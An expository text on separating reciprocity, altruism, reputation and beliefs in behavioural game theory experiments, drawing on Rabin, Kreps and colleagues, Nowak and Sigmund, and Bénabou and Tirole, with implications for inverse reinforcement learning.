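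Rabin illustrates this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the second player is forced to cooperate. The first player has nothing to be grateful for, so the kindness term is 0 and only the money counts. In the neighbours' game, cooperating would then be worth 3 and defecting 5, so a person who would have cooperated with a willing partner defects when the partner is forced to cooperate, even though the partner's move is the same in both cases.

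In a different game, what a player thinks the other expects can reverse the player's choice, even when the available moves stay the same. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers boxing. Suppose the opera lover thinks the boxing fan is going to the boxing. If the opera lover also thinks the boxing fan expects to meet there, the boxing fan's choice seems reasonable, and the opera lover goes to the boxing too. If the opera lover instead thinks the boxing fan expects them to be at the opera, the boxing fan seems to be ruining the evening on purpose, and an opera lover who is angry enough would go to the opera alone.

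Rabin points out that no payoffs attached to the moves alone could produce both choices. If the other person goes to the boxing, those payoffs would have to make boxing both better and worse than the opera. Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that depends on situations and actions, so it would need to include beliefs in the situation to describe this person correctly.

Rabin's model is deliberately simple. It leaves out ordinary altruism, and Rabin does not estimate how much weight real people put on kindness. It also implies, oddly, that someone who defects on a kind partner enjoys it more because the partner is kind. With k = 6, defecting is worth 6.5 to that person, while the money alone is worth 5. Rabin concedes that guilt is a more likely reaction.

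Another implication is that fairness matters less as the stakes rise. If the neighbours' payoffs were ten times larger, cooperating with a cooperator would mean giving up 20 instead of 2, and someone with k = 6 would defect. Rabin's example, borrowed from Robyn Dawes and Richard Thaler, is the farmers around Ithaca, New York, who leave vegetables on a roadside table with a cash box. Enough customers pay to make this worthwhile, but the farmers fasten the box to the table. Rabin takes this to mean that people steal when it becomes profitable enough. Baumann and Baumann suggest instead that most customers are simply honest and a fixed minority steals whatever it can. The farmers can afford to lose some vegetables to this minority, but not all the money. The roadside table fits both explanations, but only Rabin's implies that every customer would steal if the gain were large enough.

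### Asking for a response to every case

In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr devised a way to study reciprocity without knowing what subjects expect others to contribute. In their strategy method, subjects in a one-shot public goods game state how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. Because they answer for every case, it does not matter which one they think is likely. The experimenter then applies the stated plan of one randomly chosen member of each group, which gives everyone a reason to answer seriously.

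In a group of four where the experimenter doubles the fund, each dollar a person contributes costs them 50 cents and brings the other three a total of $1.50, no matter how much those three give. A selfish person who understands this therefore always contributes nothing, and an altruist with λ above one-third always contributes everything. Neither would match other people's contributions, but an intrinsic reciprocator would.

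Matching turns out to be the most common response. A meta-analysis by Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk, which Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) summarise in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives these shares:

| Type | Share of subjects | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 61.3% | Contribute more when others contribute more |
| Free riders | 19.2% | Contribute nothing |
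| Triangle cooperators | 10.4% | Contribute more as others do up to a point, then less |

The remaining 9% or so fit none of these patterns. If subjects understood the game, strategic reciprocity cannot explain the 61.3%, because there is no later round in which to gain from matching.

However, people might also match contributions because they dislike unequal outcomes, which economists call inequity aversion. Such a person contributes when others contribute, to avoid ending up richer than them, and holds back when others hold back, to avoid ending up poorer. Unlike Rabin's reciprocator, they would react the same way if the others had no choice about what to contribute. Confusion could also produce matching, so the 61.3% does not measure how many people value reciprocity for its own sake.

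### Who cooperates when cooperation pays

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, tested whether generous people are the ones who cooperate in repeated games. Their subjects, mostly students in the Boston area, played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version. The computer reversed one move in eight at random, so a player could not be sure that a partner's defection was intended. When the benefit was 3, always defecting was the only equilibrium for players who cared only about money. The other three versions also had equilibria that began with cooperation.

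After the repeated games, each subject divided $6 with a stranger in a dictator game. Forty-five percent gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

In the low-benefit version, where cooperation did not pay, people who gave money in the dictator game had cooperated more, by an estimated 16 percentage points. In the other versions, the estimated difference was only 4 points and not statistically significant. When cooperation paid, selfish subjects may even have been slightly less likely than generous ones to always defect. The low-benefit version had only 72 subjects, and the contrast between it and the others was significant only after the researchers controlled for personal characteristics such as age and gender. Still, this pattern would be expected if reciprocity were strategic, because generosity would then make little difference to whether people cooperate when cooperation is in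 their own interest.

Dreber and colleagues calculated which strategies would be best for people with various fixed preferences, given how the others played. An altruism weight of 0.22 fitted behaviour fairly well in the version where cooperation was not profitable. But when the benefit was 8, someone with that weight would have done best by always cooperating, which an estimated 6% of subjects did, or by retaliating only after three defections in a row, which an estimated 9% did. Inequity aversion explained behaviour no better. In the three more rewarding versions, someone with the strength of inequity aversion that the researchers tested would have done best by opening with a defection and then copying the partner, which at most 5% of subjects did.

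Money did not explain all of the subjects' choices either. When the benefit was 8, an estimated 23% of them always defected, although this earned about 21 units and the best strategy earned nearly 30. Dreber and colleagues think these subjects may have wrongly believed that cooperating would not be rewarded.

Subjects also rated their reasons for cooperating. In the more rewarding versions, between 75% and 83% rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other player, depending on what had happened in the previous round. Other motives had some influence, since subjects who put more weight on not upsetting their partner also cooperated more.

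These results count against altruism as the main reason for cooperating in repeated games, but they provide much less evidence about intrinsic reciprocity. The recipient in a dictator game has done nothing for the giver, so under Rabin's formula even someone who cares greatly about returning kindness would keep the whole $6. Dreber and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out preferences based on reciprocity or intentions.

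Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens (2012) tested reciprocity more directly. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, subjects could choose one move for the case where the current round was the last and another for the case where it was not. They could also make their move depend on whether the partner had cooperated. Someone who defected in the last round on a partner who had cooperated could not be doing so out of doubt about that partner. The design separates four types:

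| Type | Partner cooperated, not the last round | Partner cooperated, last round | Partner defected, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, cooperates strategically | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Strong reciprocator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Unconditional cooperator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Unconditional defector | Defects | Defects | Defects |

According to Dreber and colleagues, Reuben and Suetens concluded that most subjects were selfish. Cabral and colleagues (2010) also varied whether subjects knew that a round was the last. They reached the same conclusion and rejected a specific model in which people reciprocate past kindness. These experiments are the best evidence here that cooperation in repeated games is mainly strategic, because they remove the prospect of future rounds without adding doubt about the partner.

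### Playing against computers

Experimenters can also replace the other person with a computer. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2024) had 100 university students and 149 online workers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer. The subjects knew the computer's strategy, grim trigger, and had to pass a quiz on it. They therefore knew how it would react, and they had no human partner to help or repay.

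With the payoffs in this experiment, cooperating in every round was best if δ was above 0.5, and defecting in every round was best if it was below. Each subject played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ. The table gives first-round cooperation at the lowest and highest values.

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 9.5% | 76% |
| Online workers | 25.5% | 74% |

Cooperation rises sharply with δ, which shows that many people will cooperate for future earnings alone. Strategic reciprocity doesn't require any feelings towards the partner, and these subjects had little reason to have any.

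But the subjects also cooperated when it did not pay. Cooperating in the first round was the best policy in a third of the games, but students did so in 48% and online workers in 52%. Risk aversion cannot explain the excess, because it would make people defect more. Over half the subjects in each group cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which could only lose money against an opponent that always defects once the subject has defected. Only 2% of students and 1% of online workers made the best choice every time. Subjects who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning were less likely to cooperate after defecting, which suggests that inattention or misunderstanding caused some of this cooperation.

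Some subjects made a different kind of mistake. They cooperated at first, then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, although the chance of another round never changed. If two people had been playing each other, an observer might have attributed the same defection to anger or lost trust.

People can behave differently when they don't know that their opponent is a computer. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played repeatedly against a computer that followed either a generous or an extortionate strategy. Against both strategies, a person earned the most by cooperating in every round. This led to equal payoffs with the generous computer but gave the extortionate one a much larger share.

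In the first three rounds, people cooperated about 31% of the time, at similar rates with a generous computer opponent and an extortionate one. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous computer and only 33.3% with the extortionate one. Someone trying only to earn more would have learned to cooperate with both. The difference disappeared when experimenters told people beforehand that they were playing against a computer, so the extortionate strategy probably wasn't just harder to work out. People seem to have given up money to avoid rewarding a person they thought was exploiting them. This is hard to explain by strategic reciprocity alone, but intrinsic reciprocity and inequity aversion could each explain it.

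McAvoy and colleagues also used simulations to ask why people might have such motives. When two selfish learners started with random strategies in a game where cooperating meant giving up 1 so that the partner gained 2, only about 6% of pairs ended up cooperating. Most pairs cooperated if one of the two instead followed a rule that aimed for equal payoffs when one player was ahead, and for a higher total when they were roughly even. In simulated populations, this rule replaced selfish learning if players had more than about 60 chances to revise their strategies before the rules competed. A concern for fairness may therefore be common because it tends to benefit those who have it, even if they are not thinking about the payoff. Reciprocity could have strategic origins and still be something that people now value for its own sake.

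### The dispute over confusion

If people cooperate with computers by mistake, they may be making the same mistake with each other. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) tested this in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* by having people play public goods games with computers as well as with humans. Contributions to a fund shared with computers help nobody, so altruists and reciprocators should contribute nothing.

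Yet the subjects divided into the same types as in games with people. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half of subjects were conditional cooperators in this experiment and in an earlier one by Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that individuals behaved similarly in both games, and that those who misunderstood how to maximize their earnings tended to cooperate more. They concluded that researchers cannot assume that choices reveal motives.

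A misunderstanding of the game can look like reciprocity. One of their test questions was whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a given round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because each dollar contributed loses the player money whatever the others do. Someone who answers yes may match other people's contributions only because they think it will earn them more.

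The two sides also disagree about why contributions usually fall when a group plays repeatedly. *The stability of conditional cooperation* describes the main explanations. People may start out confused and learn that contributing costs them money, or they may be reciprocators who contribute less as others let them down. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations by varying whether subjects could see their own earnings and whether they could see what others contributed. Contributions fell most when subjects could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see others' contributions. More than half of the subjects said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves. Burton-Chellew and West reached a similar conclusion from 237 public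 goods games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*.

Wang and colleagues (2024) replied that better instructions remove most of the confusion. Their subjects had to answer ten questions about the game correctly before they could start. The researchers then asked them how much to contribute to earn the most, given a particular contribution by the others, and only 2.5% of subjects in one study and 4% in another misunderstood. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* also reports little confusion. Only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood their task, and leaving them out did not change the results. This evidence is weaker because people who misunderstand a game may not realise it.

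Two groups of critics were not convinced by Wang and colleagues. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the subjects in the second study still gave the wrong answer to the earlier question about whether the best contribution depends on the others. These subjects might have known what to do in a particular case but still thought their contribution could influence other people's in the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cited a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% got a question much like Wang's wrong, even after passing a quiz.

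Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they could not show that their quiz made the difference. Wang and colleagues' subjects also contributed substantial amounts when playing with computers. Fosgaard and Wengström added that the amount of confusion depends on how experimenters describe the game, for example as giving to a common fund or taking from it.

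The critics have the stronger case that confusion persists, since a quiz did not stop people from contributing when they played with computers. But confusion may not be the whole explanation. Someone may misunderstand the payoffs and also want to treat others fairly, and contributing to a computer might be a habit from dealing with people. Experiments with computers can show that a person would contribute without a social motive, but they can't rule out such a motive when that person plays with people.

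### How far the evidence divides the motives

The evidence is clearest for experienced players in long repeated games, where most cooperation appears to be strategic. Cooperation rises with the chance of future rounds even when the partner is a computer, and people's generosity in other settings barely predicts how much they cooperate. Most of Reuben and Suetens's subjects were willing to cooperate only when more rounds would follow.

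Some people cooperate even when the game is unlikely to last long enough to justify it. From earlier experiments between people, Duffy and colleagues estimated that about 16% of experienced players would cooperate in the first round at δ = 0.1. Against the computer, 9.5% of their students did. If the two groups were comparable, error could account for more than half of this cooperation. But the online workers cooperated with the computer more than 16% of the time, so the comparison supports only a rough conclusion.

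Inexperienced people in one-shot games are harder to classify. Rabin cites a survey by Dawes and Thaler that found contributions of 40% to 60% of the socially best amount in most one-shot public goods games, far more than strategic reciprocity can explain. In other experiments, 61% of people match others' contributions, and about 50% do so when playing with computers. The 11-point difference is not a reliable estimate of the share who value reciprocity for its own sake, because the figures come from different samples and some confused people may also care about reciprocity. The true share could be well above 11%, and nobody has yet measured it in a way that both sides of the confusion debate accept.

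Some of the strongest evidence for intrinsic motives comes from people's reactions to bad treatment. People give up money to refuse low offers in one-shot ultimatum games, and in the data that McAvoy and colleagues analysed, they gave up earnings for many rounds rather than cooperate with an extortioner. This refusal to cooperate disappeared when people knew they were playing against a computer. Evidence that people will pay to return kindness is less secure, because it relies heavily on public goods games in which many subjects may have misunderstood the payoffs.

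## How does concern for reputation change what people do?

A villager who takes too much water from a shared well risks retaliation from the neighbour who shares it. The neighbour may also decide that the villager was never considerate, and the rest of the village may hear about it and stop helping. People sometimes cooperate to avoid damaging their reputation, even when they have no other reason to.

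### Imitating a cooperative partner

Backward reasoning rules out cooperation between two selfish neighbours who know the well's last day, but it assumes that each is certain the other is selfish. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about this can change the outcome.

Suppose the well will be open for three more days, with the same rescaled payoffs as before (1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting on a cooperator and −0.5 for cooperating with a defector). Both neighbours are selfish, but the first thinks there is a 75% chance that the second follows tit-for-tat out of habit or principle. The following behaviour is then an equilibrium:

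| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | C | C | D |
| Second neighbour, if selfish | C | D | D |
| Second neighbour, if following tit-for-tat | C | C | C |

The reasoning again runs backward, starting with day 3, when a selfish player has nothing to lose by defecting. The selfish second neighbour knows that the first will defect on day 3 whatever happens, so has no reason to appear cooperative on day 2, when defecting brings 2.

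On day 1 the selfish second neighbour could also get 2 by defecting, but the first would then know that the second is selfish and defect on both remaining days. Cooperating on day 1 instead brings 1 that day and 2 on day 2, a total of 3. The first neighbour does best by cooperating on the first two days, which earns 3.125 on average. Defecting on day 1 would earn at most 3.

A selfish neighbour and a tit-for-tat neighbour therefore behave identically on day 1, and only on day 2 could an observer tell them apart.

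This equilibrium requires the first neighbour to be at least two-thirds confident, but much less confidence is enough in a longer game. Let q be the chance that the second neighbour follows tit-for-tat, and n the number of days left. Kreps and colleagues' argument, with the neighbours' payoffs, goes like this:

- A selfish second neighbour who defects on a cooperating partner gets at most 2. The first neighbour then knows the truth, and both defect from then on.
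- The first neighbour can always cooperate until the second defects, and defect after that. This earns 1 a day from a tit-for-tat partner and loses at most 0.5 to a selfish one, so the first neighbour can expect at least qn − 0.5.
- A player who follows tit-for-tat never ends up more than 2.5 behind the partner. By imitating tit-for-tat, the selfish second neighbour can therefore earn nearly as much as the first. After allowing for the worst cases, cooperating today is worth at least q(n − 2) − 4.

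Imitation is better than defection if q(n − 2) − 4 is more than 2, which means n > 6/q + 2. If q is 10%, a selfish second neighbour will imitate tit-for-tat while more than 62 days remain.

Kreps and colleagues also proved that the number of days on which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. In the equilibria that are best for the players, nobody defects while more than 63 days remain. In a 1,000-day game, the neighbours would cooperate for at least the first 937 days. Cooperation could break down much closer to the end, because these limits are loose.

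Cooperation can continue even if neither neighbour is fooled. Suppose the first finds out that the second is selfish, but the second does not know that the first has found out. The second goes on imitating tit-for-tat, and the first pretends to be taken in to keep the cooperation going. An observer could record years of restraint between two selfish people, at least one of whom knows that the other is selfish.

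In another version of the model, each neighbour thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to taking advantage of them. Cooperation can again last until near the end, but only if both think this. Even then it isn't guaranteed, because the game also has equilibria without lasting cooperation.

### Whether people really do this

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which most subjects played 30 matches. In their eight-round game with payoffs more favourable to cooperation (g = 1 and ℓ of about 1.4), first-round cooperation rose with experience to nearly 90%, while last-round cooperation fell. Subjects learned to cooperate until a certain round, provided their partner did too, and then to defect. That round came earlier with experience, but the change was so slow that first-round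 cooperation had still not begun to fall by the thirtieth match.

Longer games seem to increase cooperation mainly by making successful cooperation more valuable, rather than by making it hard for people to reason backward through all the rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by comparing a four-round game with an eight-round game that had harsher payoffs, chosen so that p*, the lowest belief at which cooperation is worthwhile, was about 0.4 in both. First-round cooperation was similar in the two games, mostly between 40% and 60%.

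Kreps and colleagues' model predicts early cooperation with a late collapse, but reciprocators who expect their partners to defect at the end could produce the same pattern. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model more directly. As Embrey and colleagues describe the design, each subject made 200 choices, either in 20 ten-round games, where they could build a reputation with each partner, or in 200 one-round games. In other versions, the experimenters varied the chance of meeting a pre-programmed opponent, which changed how much a reputation was worth.

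Andreoni and Miller found strong support for the reputation model, but they also found "homemade altruism", their term for a tendency to cooperate that subjects brought with them to the experiment. The two findings fit together because imitating a cooperative person works only if partners think such people might exist. Some real altruism in a population therefore gives selfish people a reason to behave like altruists.

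### Help from third parties

People may also help someone they have never dealt with because they know that person has helped others. This is called indirect reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled it in a population where the same two people are very unlikely to meet twice (*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*).

In each round, the model pairs people at random and makes one of each pair the potential donor. The donor can give up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. A donor's image is good after helping and bad after refusing, and it stays that way until they next have to choose. A donor knows the recipient's image with probability q. A "discriminator" helps everyone except those they know to have a bad image, while a defector never helps.

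Imagine a single defector among discriminators. Refusing to help saves c, but the next time the defector needs help, the donor will know about the refusal with probability q and will refuse in turn. The expected loss is then q × b, so helping pays only if q × b is more than c, or

q > c/b.

This condition is not sufficient by itself, because someone who refuses may never need help again. Nowak and Sigmund calculated that the average number of rounds must also be more than (bq + c)/(bq − c). If helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 3, the minimum is as follows:

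| Chance that the donor knows the recipient's image | Average number of rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 2 |
| 50% | More than 5 |
| 40% | More than 11 |
| 33% or less | No number is enough |

Gossip and small communities both raise q, the probability of knowing someone's reputation. In one set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen people saw each decision. Over many generations, strategies willing to help strangers made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Villagers may therefore help each other more than city dwellers do, even if they care no more about each other, because more people will hear if they refuse.

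Nowak and Sigmund also simulated players who took their own image into account. When everybody saw every decision, players with the most common strategy helped only until their own score was just above neutral. When there were few witnesses, they kept helping until their score was four points above neutral, because most good deeds went unnoticed. An observer would see much more generosity from such players while they were building their reputations than afterwards.

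The mix of strategies in the simulations never settled permanently. Unconditional helpers gradually spread among discriminators, since both do equally well when nobody defects. Defectors could then exploit the unconditional helpers, until discriminators took over again.

Image scoring is also flawed because it lowers a discriminator's score for refusing to help a defector, as if the refusal were selfish. Robert Sugden had proposed a rule in 1986 that avoids this by taking the recipient's record into account, so that refusing to help someone with a bad reputation does not harm one's own. Onlookers need more information to follow this rule, because they have to judge why someone refused.

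### Giving in front of an audience

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole add the judgement of onlookers to what a person values. In a simplified version without material rewards, someone who gives an amount a gets

value = v × a − cost of giving a + x × γ × (onlookers' estimate of v, given a).

Here v is how much the person values giving for its own sake, x is how visible the gift is and γ is how much the person wants to appear generous. Onlookers cannot see v, so they estimate it from the gift. The full model also includes payment for good deeds and a wish not to appear greedy.

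Visibility encourages people to give more, but how much more depends on how much they care about appearances (γ). A large public gift may therefore come from someone who is very generous or from someone who badly wants to seem so, and greater visibility magnifies the differences due to γ. If γ were the same for everyone, onlookers could allow for it by subtracting the same amount from every gift.

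A numerical example shows how the two effects combine. Let the cost of giving be a²/2, and let v and γ vary independently across people, each following a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The average γ is also 1. Each person then gives v + xγs, where s is how much onlookers raise their estimate of v for each extra unit someone gives. If onlookers interpret gifts correctly, s satisfies s(1 + x²s²) = 1, which gives these values:

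| Visibility x | Average extra giving because of onlookers | Rise in the estimate of v per extra unit given |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

People give more when others are more likely to see it, but the same amount is then weaker evidence of generosity. The best evidence is a gift that the giver expected nobody to see. Bénabou and Tirole note that people widely regard anonymous donations as the most admirable, yet these are typically less than 1% of all donations.

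Payment creates similar doubt about a giver's motive. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people whether they would join a blood donor programme. The table shows how many agreed:

| | No payment | About $7 | About $7, which they could pass on to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | 28% | 37% | 33% |

The increase among men was not statistically significant, but the fall among women was large, and it disappeared when they could give the money away. Bénabou and Tirole's model would predict this if women care more than men about appearing caring, to others or to themselves, but the experiment did not measure whether they do. An observer who saw only the women's response to $7 might wrongly conclude that they disliked money or did not care about patients.

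Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people act differently when others can see what they do. Patricia Funk studied what happened when Switzerland introduced voting by mail, which made voting easier but also hid who had voted. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell. Convenience alone should have increased turnout, so some people had probably been going to the polls partly because their neighbours would notice.

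### Avoiding knowledge of the consequences

The same model applies when the onlooker is the person making the choice. People often forget their exact motives but remember what they did, so they may judge their own character by their actions. Bénabou and Tirole show that wanting to think well of oneself in this way leads to the same value formula as wanting to impress others.

Self-image could explain why people behave generously even when nobody else can identify them. It may also explain the result of an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang on what they call "moral wiggle room". They let people remain ignorant of how their choices would affect someone else. Many people who would otherwise have acted altruistically chose not to find out, and then made the selfish choice.

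At the well, this would be like a neighbour who leaves water whenever they see that the other's tank is low, but avoids looking at it. Someone who cared about the other's water supply would want to look, but not looking helps someone who mainly wants to avoid feeling selfish, because taking the water seems more excusable if the tank might be full. Some people may not bother to look, so avoidance alone doesn't prove that a person is protecting their self-image. But if people are generous when they can't help knowing how their choice affects someone else, and selfish when they can avoid knowing, their generosity cannot come only from concern for that person.

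### How people judge each other's motives

Onlookers who want to judge a refusal correctly need to consider what the person who refused believed. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), built this kind of judgement into a simulated player called the Bayesian Reciprocator. With a single partner, it makes choices by this rule:

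value = own payoff + (partner's payoff × probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator).

The altruism weight λ therefore rises towards 1 as the player becomes more confident that the partner has the same values, and falls towards 0 as that confidence disappears. If giving costs 1 and brings the partner 3, the player gives whenever the probability that the partner has the same values is above one-third.

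The player works out the probability with Bayes' rule. Suppose Bob starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that Alice is a Bayesian Reciprocator, a 25% chance that she is purely selfish and a 25% chance that she is an unconditional altruist. If nobody makes mistakes, Bob should draw these conclusions from a single choice by Alice:

| Situation | If Alice gives | If Alice keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First move of the game | 67% reciprocator, 33% altruist | Selfish |
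| Bob has just refused to give | Altruist | 67% reciprocator, 33% selfish |

In the first situation, keeping the money shows that Alice is selfish, but in the second it raises the probability that she is a reciprocator. A reciprocator would keep the money there because Bob's refusal made him seem selfish. Bob therefore has to consider what Alice believes about him to interpret her choice.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated populations where costs, benefits and available choices differed in every interaction. It became the most common type when the same players interacted at least three times. It also succeeded when players never met twice, if others saw enough of their choices. Watching others interact helped players tell altruists from reciprocators sooner, because only altruists kept helping people whom everyone knew to be selfish. When every interaction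 was public, cooperation survived even if more than 20% of actions were mistakes. But selfish players took over when onlookers misperceived actions at least 7.5% of the time.

The selfish players in these populations were easy to identify because they considered only the payoff from the current choice and never tried to make a good impression. A selfish player like those Kreps and colleagues describe would give to Bob for as long as doing so was in the player's interest, and Bob would mistake this player for a reciprocator or an altruist. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player can't fake the Bayesian Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. This is true while the faking lasts, but a player who is faking will behave differently once reputation no longer matters.

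Real people also infer motives from choices. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), 83 participants watched four computer-controlled characters choose between two ways of dividing points, and then predicted each character's next choice. One character maximised the total for both players, one maximised its own points, one tried to get ahead of the other player and one tried to lose points.

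A single choice rarely identified the character. For example, the first three would all choose an option that gave them 4 more points and the other player 2 fewer. The researchers found that a model in which people gradually adjust their estimates of another's motives predicted participants' guesses better than models in which people sort others into fixed types. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' three types therefore probably simplify how people judge each other.

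In a second experiment, 73 people took turns choosing and predicting in groups of four to eight. Stanley and colleagues estimated that participants valued their own points about three times as much as the other person's, an altruism weight of roughly a third. Most had a positive altruism weight, but for 27% it was negative, meaning that they preferred the other person to get less. An estimated 16% preferred to receive fewer points themselves, though it seems unlikely that so many really did. The participants were unpaid students, so carelessness may explain part of both figures.

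Nobody could retaliate within a single game, so Stanley and colleagues treat each choice as a sign of how the chooser values outcomes for both players. But participants knew how likely they were to meet the same identifiable people again, with the roles reversed. A participant who gave up a point may have been generous or may have wanted others to notice and be generous later. The researchers leave reciprocity between games for future work.

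People who know that others will judge their motives can choose their actions with that in mind, and the judges can allow for this. An outside observer then sees behaviour that people chose partly for the impression it makes.

### A good name as something people value

People can use a good reputation to get something else, such as cooperation from a partner or help from a stranger, but they may also care about it for its own sake. A villager who is about to move away for good might still be ashamed if the neighbours thought them greedy. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can value reputation because it attracts better partners, or because they enjoy esteem and find shame painful. Both reasons produce the same term in the formula, so we can't tell from the size of people's gifts which one motivates them.

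Changing who can see the gift, and what the giver knows about its effect, would help to separate the motives. The table shows what someone with only one motive would do, if the motive is strong enough to justify the cost:

| Motive | A possible future partner sees | Only strangers see, and will never meet the giver again | Nobody sees | Nobody sees, and the giver can avoid learning whether the gift helps |
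|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future benefits from a good reputation | Gives | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Pleasure in other people's good opinion | Gives | Gives | Keeps | Keeps |
| Wanting to think well of oneself | Gives | Gives | Gives | May avoid learning, then keep |
| Concern for the recipient | Gives | Gives | Gives | Finds out, then gives if it helps |

The second column separates people who want future benefits from those who enjoy esteem. This distinction is hard to test cleanly because people who have spent their lives among acquaintances may behave out of habit as if they will meet everyone again. The third column has a similar weakness, because subjects may suspect that the experimenter can see what they do, and then a gift meant to impress looks like one made in private.

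A complementary test would keep the audience but remove the practical benefits of a good reputation. Suppose the village guaranteed everyone the same future help, whatever their neighbours thought of them. Someone who had shared water only to secure that help would stop, while someone who valued a good name would keep sharing as long as the neighbours could see.

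## Why can behaviour alone not separate values from expectations?

An observer who sees only what people do must infer both what each person wants and what each person expects of the others. Researchers use the term "identification" for whether the data, however plentiful, could single out one explanation. Watching for longer helps when data are scarce, but not when identification fails, because more than one explanation would fit even an endless record.

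### Two ways to misjudge a neighbour

Suppose a selfish neighbour at the well faces the usual daily payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with a 90% chance of another day after each one. By the earlier calculation, they will cooperate with anyone they think is at least 6% likely to reciprocate. They think their partner is 30% likely to do so, so they cooperate. The partner does too, and the two share the water fairly for years.

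An observer who ignores the future sees someone settle for 3 litres every day when they could have had 5. Concern for the partner would explain this only if the altruism weight λ is at least two-thirds (3 + 3λ ≥ 5). The observer would then predict that the neighbour would also give up 2 litres so that a passing stranger could have 3. To someone with λ = 0.7, the stranger's 3 litres are worth 2.1, slightly more than the 2 litres given up. But the neighbour is selfish and would refuse, because they would lose 2 litres and gain nothing. A machine that used this estimate to manage the neighbour's water would give away water the neighbour wanted to keep. More observation would not correct the mistake, since each further day of cooperation would count as more evidence of altruism.

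An observer can also make the opposite mistake and judge kind people selfish, as with two travellers who share the well for one day and never meet again. Both have the reciprocal preferences of Rabin's model with k = 6, so each would give up 2 litres for a companion who willingly shows restraint, but only if at least 80% sure that the companion will. Each has had bad luck with strangers and puts the chance at 50%, so both take all they can. If the observer fits an altruism weight λ to their choices, each traveller chose 1 + λ (defecting on a defector) over 5λ (cooperating with one), so λ is at most a quarter. A weight of zero fits, and the observer has no reason to suspect that either traveller would have shared with someone they trusted.

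Unconditional altruists are harder to misjudge in this way, since anyone with a fixed weight above a quarter would cooperate in this game even if they were certain of betrayal. An observer is likely to overlook people whose kindness is mild or depends on how they expect others to behave.

### Trading beliefs against payoffs

Both mistakes have the same source. Someone deciding whether to cooperate weighs up each thing the partner might do:

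advantage of cooperating = sum, over what the partner might do, of (probability that the partner does it × how much better off cooperating leaves the person in that case)

Each term is a product of a belief and a payoff. If we double the belief and halve the payoff, the product and the choice stay the same. The table shows two people, each of whom thinks the partner follows either grim trigger or always defect. The first has the rescaled payoffs of the neighbours' game at δ = 0.9, where cooperating with a grim-trigger partner brings 10 instead of 2.

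| | Chance of grim trigger | Gain from cooperating if so | Loss from cooperating if not | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 8 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35 |
| Second person | 50% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35 |

The first has little faith in the partner but cares a great deal about the water that lasting cooperation would bring. The second trusts the partner more, cares less about that water and hates being cheated more. Under the noisy-choice rule with the same β, they are equally likely to open with cooperation, so an observer could not tell them apart by their opening moves, even after watching them start ten thousand such relationships.

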